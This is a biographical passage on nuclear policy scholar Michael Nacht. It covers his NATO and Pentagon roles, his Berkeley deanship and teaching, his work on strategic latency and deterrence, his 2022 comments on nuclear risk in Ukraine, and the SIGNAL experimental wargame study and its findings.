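Nacht also chaired NATO's High Level Group, where officials from allied capitals discuss nuclear policy and advise their defense ministers. The United States chairs the group, so the role came with his Pentagon post.

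The group dealt with a difficult subject, the nuclear bombs that the United States kept at bases in Europe for American and allied aircraft to carry. In October 2009, Germany's new coalition government said it would seek the removal of those on German soil. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration kept the aircraft and bombs available and left any change to a joint decision by the alliance. NATO leaders declared in November 2010, six months after Nacht left, that the alliance would remain nuclear as long as nuclear weapons existed. The group meets in private, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced that outcome.

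The full name of his award is the Department of Defense Medal for Distinguished Public Service. CCST describes it as an honor for non-career civilians, which fits with career employees having a separate top award. Senior appointees often receive the medal when they leave, so it shows that the department valued his service but is little evidence of his part in any one decision.

### US-Russian limits after New START

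New START took effect in February 2011 and allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty limits on either country's strategic weapons.

The promise to non-nuclear countries lasted better. The Trump administration repeated it in its 2018 review, but widened the exception to cover other kinds of non-nuclear attack that might become as dangerous as biological weapons. The Biden administration kept it in 2022. It also decided against declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, the step McKeon had feared in 2010.

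## Berkeley: the deanship, teaching and experimental wargames

Between his posts in the Clinton and Obama administrations, Nacht spent ten years as dean of the Goldman School of Public Policy at the University of California, Berkeley. He returned to teaching there after leaving the Pentagon. In his later research, he went back to a problem he had acknowledged in 1974, the lack of data on how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

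### The Goldman School from 1998 to 2008

Berkeley founded the school in 1969, when few American universities taught public policy as a subject of its own. Students in its main degree, a two-year master's, study economics, statistics, law and political analysis and work on problems for real clients. The faculty come from fields as different as physics and social psychology, according to the *Goldman School of Public Policy* page in UC Berkeley's 2022–23 catalogue. The school is still fairly small, and its *2025 Impact Report* lists 305 graduate students.

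The school owes its present name to a $10 million gift from the Richard and Rhoda Goldman Fund, a San Francisco foundation, in 1997, before Nacht arrived. The fund later authorized another $5 million, and J., a Jewish newspaper in San Francisco, reported that the school had doubled the size of its graduate program since the first gift. Applications had risen almost 30 percent in a year. The report is undated, but Richard Goldman, who died in 2010, commented on the second grant, so the grant was probably made while Nacht was dean.

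That growth is the best-documented change of his deanship, though he began with money that others had raised. While he was dean, U.S. News & World Report ranked the school first in the country for public policy analysis, according to his biographies from CCST and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin's biography describes this as the school's first time at the top of that ranking. Neither biography mentions any professors he hired, degrees he introduced or buildings he added.

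U.S. News bases its public affairs rankings on a survey of deans, directors and department chairs. For a specialty such as policy analysis, it counts how many of them name a school as excellent. The result measures reputation among people who run similar schools and does not directly measure teaching, research or what graduates go on to do. The ranking also covers only one specialty. In 2023 the school again came first in policy analysis but fourth among public affairs programs overall, according to the Goldman School of Public Policy (2023).

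A dean can help a school's reputation by recruiting well and raising money, but most of it rests on work that professors have done over many years. Policy analysis had been the Berkeley school's specialty since long before 1998. The school had also kept or regained its first place fifteen years after Nacht stepped down. By then Henry Brady had served as dean from 2009 to 2021, as EITM Institute's *Henry Brady* records, and David Wilson had succeeded him. Nacht can fairly claim that the school's standing rose while he was dean, but the ranking doesn't show how much he contributed and how much his colleagues did.

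### The nuclear security course and textbook

Nacht's course on nuclear security drew on both halves of his education. Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and nuclear engineering department offered it jointly, so future officials and engineers took it together. The Goldman School also lets students combine its master's degree with one in nuclear engineering.

Nacht wrote the textbook *Nuclear Security: The Nexus Among Science, Technology, and Policy*, published in December 2021, with Michael Frank and Stan Prussin, a Berkeley nuclear engineer. As the subtitle suggests, the book treats the physics and the politics as one subject. A student who wants to know how quickly a country could build a bomb needs to understand its enrichment plants as well as its government.

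### Strategic latency and cross-domain deterrence

That question is one of strategic latency, the potential of a technology, often a civilian one, to give a state or group decisive military power later. Nacht and Zachary Davis, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, helped to edit two collections on the subject for the laboratory, *Strategic Latency and World Power* (2014) and *Strategic Latency: Red, White, and Blue* (2018).

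A civilian uranium enrichment plant can have a lot of military potential. Of every 1,000 uranium atoms in nature, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. If no uranium-235 is lost, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to make reactor fuel that is 4 percent uranium-235. It then has to remove only about 167 more to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 percent uranium-235. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of making bomb material. Even when inspectors can measure that potential, other governments still have to guess whether the country wants a bomb.

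Nacht also wrote about cross-domain deterrence, the use of a threat in one field to deter an action in another. His chapter with Patricia Schuster and Eva Uribe, "Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy", appeared in a 2019 book edited by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay. Gartzke directs the San Diego research center cPASS, which lists Nacht as a collaborator.

The Obama administration made a threat of this kind in its 2011 strategy for cyberspace, when it reserved the right to answer a hostile cyberattack with military force. Such a threat gives a government more choices, because it need not have a matching cyber weapon ready. But a proportionate response is harder to judge. An attacker who plans to black out a city for a day without killing anyone may doubt that the United States would bomb anything in return, and so not be deterred.

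### Interviews in 2003 and 2022

As dean, Nacht discussed American foreign policy after September 11 on *Conversations with History*, a Berkeley interview program hosted by Harry Kreisler. UCTV's *Changing Paradigms in National Security Policy, with Michael Nacht* (2003) dates the program to April 7, two days before American troops took Baghdad. In 2002, the Bush administration had announced that it would act against some threats before they fully formed, instead of relying on deterrence. According to UCTV's summary, Nacht discussed how foreign policy was made and how it was changing, but the summary does not include his opinion of the change.

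In March 2022, twelve days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Lindsay Morgan of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation asked Nacht in his *Ukraine Series* interview (2022) whether the war could lead to a nuclear confrontation. He put the chance at perhaps 20 percent and called it the most serious danger of a nuclear crisis since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Nacht did not expect an all-out nuclear exchange. He thought the stalemate still held for long-range weapons, but he was worried about short-range, low-yield ones. By his figures, Russia had about 2,000 of these and the United States had no more than 200 at five NATO bases in Europe. Russian leaders might believe they could use one without NATO responding in kind, which he called a "hyper dangerous mistake".

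Part of this argument rested on what he called a Russian doctrine to "escalate to deescalate", the limited use of nuclear weapons to stop NATO from answering a Russian conventional attack. He credited the doctrine to General Valery Gerasimov, but Russian military writers had discussed the idea in 1999, long before Gerasimov became chief of the general staff. Specialists still disagree about whether it is official doctrine. If it is not, the 2,000 weapons are still dangerous, but there is less reason to think Moscow has a settled plan to use them early.

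Nacht wanted a "very credible retaliatory capability" against this threat, though he did not say whether the United States needed more short-range weapons for this. He also favored letting Ukraine have Poland's Russian-built fighter jets. Russia had warned that it would treat countries supplying weapons as combatants. He thought this was a bluff but admitted that calling it was risky. Washington turned down Poland's plan that month, but Poland sent jets in 2023 and Russia did not attack it. That outcome fits his judgment about the bluff, but it can't show whether 20 percent was a good estimate, since an event with a one-in-five chance usually does not happen.

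Nacht misremembered some details in the interview, including about his own career, so it is better evidence of his opinions than of dates. He said he had chaired NATO's High Level Group for two years, but he held the Pentagon post that came with the chairmanship for only one. He also remembered Jiang Zemin as China's president in the early Obama years, when the president was Hu Jintao.

### The case for experimental wargames

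Nacht's concern about low-yield weapons is part of the dispute over smaller nuclear options that he and Greenwood wrote about in 1974. More than forty years later, he joined a project that tried to collect some evidence on it.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. Governments have traditionally brought together a small group of senior officials to talk through one or two crises. In Berkeley's announcement of the project, *Bringing out the science of wargames* (Vu, 2019), Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineering researcher at the university, explained that with so few players and scenarios, the organizers may learn only how those particular people would react.

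*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a *Science* article on which Nacht was the fifth of six authors, proposed a different approach, the experimental wargame. It argued that cheap game-design software and cloud computing had made it possible to run the same game with very large numbers of people. Researchers could then change one condition, such as the weapons available, and compare what players did. The article also looked at where other scholars had searched for data, and its references include studies of online worlds such as Second Life.

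To try out the method the article argued for, Berkeley worked with Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the two weapons laboratories where Nacht had been a consultant, and built an online game called SIGNAL. Students had a prototype ready in four months, and the team opened the game to the public in May 2019. Vu names Nacht as a principal investigator who brought in the laboratories and helped with the game's structure and the data analysis. He said that wargaming had offered "a great deal of theory and very little data".

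### How SIGNAL works

Three players control the imaginary countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Lakkaraju and Reddie explained in a talk that the designers avoided real countries so that players would not act out national stereotypes. An online game takes 60 to 90 minutes.

Players compete for the highest score over five rounds. They earn points by building towns, cities and bases, by gathering resources, and by not losing territory. They can do well without fighting, but one player's gain is another's loss. Each round has three phases:

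1. In the signaling phase, players put tokens on the map to show where they might act, and lay out action cards face down. The backs of the cards reveal whether they are for building, conventional attack or nuclear attack. A player can bluff, but preparing a card costs a token.
2. In the action phase, players take turns in random order and decide which of the prepared cards to use.
3. In the upkeep phase, players collect income, support their populations and count their scores.

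Green and Purple have nuclear weapons and Orange has none. In the control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the treatment games, they also had two "tailored" weapons, a low-yield one that destroys a single hexagon and one that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers recorded whether anyone used a nuclear weapon, who did so first and what kind it was.

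### What the SIGNAL experiment found

Reddie and Goldblum (2023) report the main results in *Evidence of the unthinkable*. Nacht is not an author, but they thank him among the colleagues who commented on their work. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* also attributes the analysis to two members of the project. The findings below are therefore theirs rather than Nacht's.

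Reddie and Goldblum analyzed 425 games with 1,275 players, 850 of whom had nuclear weapons. They recruited players from a Berkeley social science laboratory, from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for online tasks, and from whoever else was available. They compared the two kinds of game with logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x

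Here p is the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during a game, and x is 1 if tailored weapons are available and 0 if not. The estimates were 0.981 for b₀ and 0.021 for b₁. Solving for p gives 72.7 percent without tailored weapons and 73.1 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

They also gave 208 people a survey with similar choices. Respondents advised a country's leader on how to respond to a rival's plan to build a nearby military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. The percentages in the table follow from the published regression estimates in the same way.

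| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | No |
| Game: any nuclear use before the final round | 61% | 66% | No |
| Survey: any recommendation of nuclear use | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use as the first choice | 9% | 15% | No |
| Survey: any recommendation of high-yield use | 33% | 20% | Yes |

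Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round in one test because players knew nobody could retaliate after it. The gap between the two kinds of game grew, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The survey gave a stronger result. Respondents given tailored weapons were about twice as likely to recommend some nuclear use, but less likely to recommend a high-yield weapon. They seem to have treated the smaller weapons partly as a substitute for the larger ones. The effect was weaker when the researchers counted only first choices, so many respondents included a nuclear attack among their recommendations but did not rank it first.

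The two researchers find limited support for the fear that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely, and most of it comes from the survey. The game does not show that the weapons are harmless, because its margin of error allows for anything from a one-third fall in the odds of nuclear use to a rise of more than half.

A larger reason for caution is that players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of games even when they had only the most destructive kind, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945. Something that restrains real leaders was evidently weak or missing in the game, so it may also be a poor guide to how those leaders would respond to a new weapon.

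### Whether ordinary players can stand in for leaders

Some specialists doubt that online volunteers can teach governments much about nuclear decisions, because these players have no advisers, no army and no citizens to lose. Reddie and Goldblum cite *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, by Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019), for this objection. The library record of that exchange in *Science* lists the five critics and all six people who wrote *Next-generation wargames*, including Nacht, so he evidently signed a reply.

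In their later article, Reddie and Goldblum answered with data from the game. They asked players about their education, their knowledge of nuclear issues and any work in national security, and found only negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more and fewer such players. They also cited research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little evidence that elites and the public make different decisions.

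This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the claim that expertise changes everything. Games that included more players with national security experience were significantly more likely to involve the use of high-yield weapons. The objection is also about responsibility as well as knowledge, since someone who has worked in national security is still not a president, and no online game can give players that responsibility.

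Experimental games may be most useful for comparing conditions. If the same kind of player behaves differently when only the weapons change, the weapons are the likely cause, even if the overall level of violence is unrealistic. The Hoover Institution, which is building an archive of wargames at Stanford, similarly holds that games can help explain why a particular outcome occurred but do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

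### Language models as players

The SIGNAL team had hoped to use its records to train computer players that would compete with people and with each other. Language models have since offered another way to create such players. In 2025 Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, reviewed 100 recent works on the use of these models in wargames. They were especially interested in open-ended games, where players describe their moves in ordinary language and a judge decides what happens.

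SIGNAL has fixed rules and needs no judge, which keeps conditions the same from one game to the next but limits what players can do. A language model can play or judge an open-ended game as often as researchers like, which eases the trade-off between a rich scenario and a large number of games. But those games show how the model behaves, and researchers would still need human games to find out whether people act the same way. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense, treats the ability to put human players in complex situations as the core of wargaming. It also suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a duty to consider how AI systems will learn about nuclear war from what strategists write.

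The available sources contain little from Nacht himself on AI. The 2019 announcement includes his comment about data but does not attribute the plan for computer players to him. The 2022 interview did not cover AI.

### His title and academic honors

Some sources call Nacht a professor and others a lecturer. Berkeley's 2022–23 catalogue lists him as the Thomas and Alison Schneider Professor of Public Policy, and its separate list of lecturers does not include him. But the page still names Brady as dean, so its faculty list probably dates from about 2021.

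Nacht's most recent title comes from an appearance at Berkeley on May 10, 2023, with Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START. The Commonwealth Club (2023) listed him as "Schneider Chair Emeritus and Professor, The Graduate School". At Berkeley, a professor of the Graduate School is a retired faculty member who remains active in teaching or research. In the March 2022 interview, he was introduced as the chair's current holder, so he probably retired from it between those dates, at about 80.

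The Schneider chair is an endowed professorship, which universities usually give to senior scholars. Nacht also sat on the council of the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), which advises the state government on scientific questions. CCST described him as a serving member in about 2011.
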